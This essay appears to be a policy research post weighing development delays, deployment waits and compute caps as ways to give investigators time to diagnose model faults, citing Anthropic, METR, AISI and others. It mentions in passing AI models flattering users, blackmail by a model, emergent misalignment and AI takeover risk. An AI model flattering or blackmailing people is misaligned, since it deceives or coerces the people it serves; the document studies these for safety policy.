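Other measures would slow development more. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed, among other measures, letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two measures, because a compute cap slows research immediately, whereas a wait before using new models has more effect later.

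### How much time investigators would gain

Investigators need time between the end of one training run and the start of the next. A measure that slows development can give them a lot of this time while hardly delaying dangerous capabilities, or it can delay those capabilities substantially while giving investigators little extra time.

Anthropic's six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, but it gives investigators six more weeks before the next pretraining run. Suppose that run was due to start on 20 November and will now start on 1 January. Investigators who need 47 days to explain a fault would have had to notice it by 4 October to finish before the original date. They now have until 15 November, six days after the release of Mythos 5.2. The delay helps only with that run, and only with faults that developers can correct there.

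A 14-day wait, on the other hand, doesn't necessarily give investigators more time before the next run. It restricts what the new model may do, but the company can start training a successor the next day with help from an older model. During the wait, the new model can't write graders or prepare data for its successor. If investigators find a serious fault by then, the company can keep the model away from such work before it passes the fault on.

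A stricter rule could also forbid the company from training the next version during the wait. That would set a minimum length for the training interval, so a 60-day wait would leave time for any diagnosis that took less than 60 days, provided somebody noticed the fault at the start. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers such a rule and rejects it. Companies would have a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing, and better training methods would accumulate unused until the wait ended. The next model might then be a much larger advance over the old one, so causes found in the old model would be less likely to still apply. These drawbacks are real, but a wait that doesn't restrict training does much less for root-cause feedback.

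### Which investigations would fit

Fourteen days would be enough to explain a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI diagnosed in about a week. It would also be enough for automated agents to repair a known fault that already has a benchmark. It would not have been enough for Anthropic's 47-day investigation, even if agents had shortened that to 20 days, as in the earlier hypothetical example.

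A six-week wait would have been five days too short for that investigation. A 60-day wait would have covered it, and would just cover the eight weeks that METR and Anthropic agreed on for METR's own investigation, but not an extension. AISI's work on Mythos 5 took 87 days, so only the 90-day wait would have covered it. None of the proposed waits would cover the four months between the discovery of misalignment from narrow training and the account of its mechanism, or the roughly one year Anthropic may have needed to explain the blackmail.

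Even an investigation that fits into the waiting period may fail to find a root cause, as Anthropic's did. A wait of 60 to 90 days seems long enough to learn how a model behaves and to trace a simple fault to broken data, but it is probably too short to trace faults that built up across several generations of models.

Part of any delay would also pass before investigators noticed a fault, and the Claude incidents went unnoticed for months. Longer tests may help. According to annawang, more capable models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among many agents, so a delay that started at 10 days might have to grow to 90.

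In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) suggests another way to find faults sooner. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would probably find faults that the company's own tests had missed, but they would also be exposed to those faults and to misuse of the model by others. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse filters are not yet good enough, so under Patel's rule it could not currently use such a model in capabilities research at all.

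### Competitors

The most common objection to a delay is that competitors will use it to catch up. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is consistent with the finding that the delay barely slows dangerous capabilities, because a company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers even if its research has hardly slowed.

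A law would solve much of this problem among US companies, since they would all have to wait. It would not bind Chinese companies, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US can slow down anyway. By Parrack's figures, the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. With equally capable models, the US company might therefore do research 1.9 times as fast. If it gave up part of that lead, it could still match Chinese research with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety.

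Parrack adds that rushing loses time too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The AI Futures Project points out that slower US progress would slow China too, because the US models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's own answer is that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

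These replies are convincing for delays of weeks or a few months, but less so for longer ones, because the compute advantage depends on export controls that China may get around. Parrack also warns that the US lead means little if China can steal the models.

### Whether a year or two is enough

Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks a year or two would not make the risk very small. He doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in that time, even with AI's help. He thinks this will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a long enough wait probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate one. If China refused, he thinks the US should continue as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because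 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei himself forecast in 2025 that a reliable scan for a model's faults would probably take until 2030 to 2035 to develop, which gives some support to Lifland's view. AI may have sped up that work since then, but an extra year or two would be enough only if the speedup were large.

The current proposals would provide less than the year or two that Amodei asked for. A 90-day wait would cause a median delay of at most about five months. Larsen and Dean's compute cap would come closer, but they think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

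### How developers use the time

Extra time improves diagnosis only if somebody spends it on diagnosis. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and Parekh reports that more than 100 others are following. Much of the work is security work, such as protecting model weights and fixing the more than 18,000 security issues the company found in its own systems. Such work makes theft harder but doesn't show researchers why a model misbehaves.

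Some of the work done during a delay may help more directly. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic is also cleaning its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning tasks. Flawed tasks were among the suspected causes of Mythos 5's behaviour, so the company might fix a fault without ever proving its cause.

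Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is real. One commenter on the StanislavKrym post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei's September plan offers a better safeguard, since it would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators could check when training runs start and what the staff do in the meantime.

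The AI Futures Project would go further and require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research that they publish. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to examine where such compute should come from. In one case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51% without delaying any capability. Under the rules Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

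The starting probability and the rate at which safety research reduces the danger are both assumptions. For diagnosis, the model probably understates how much time matters, because more compute lets a developer train several test models at once but doesn't speed up people's decisions about the results.
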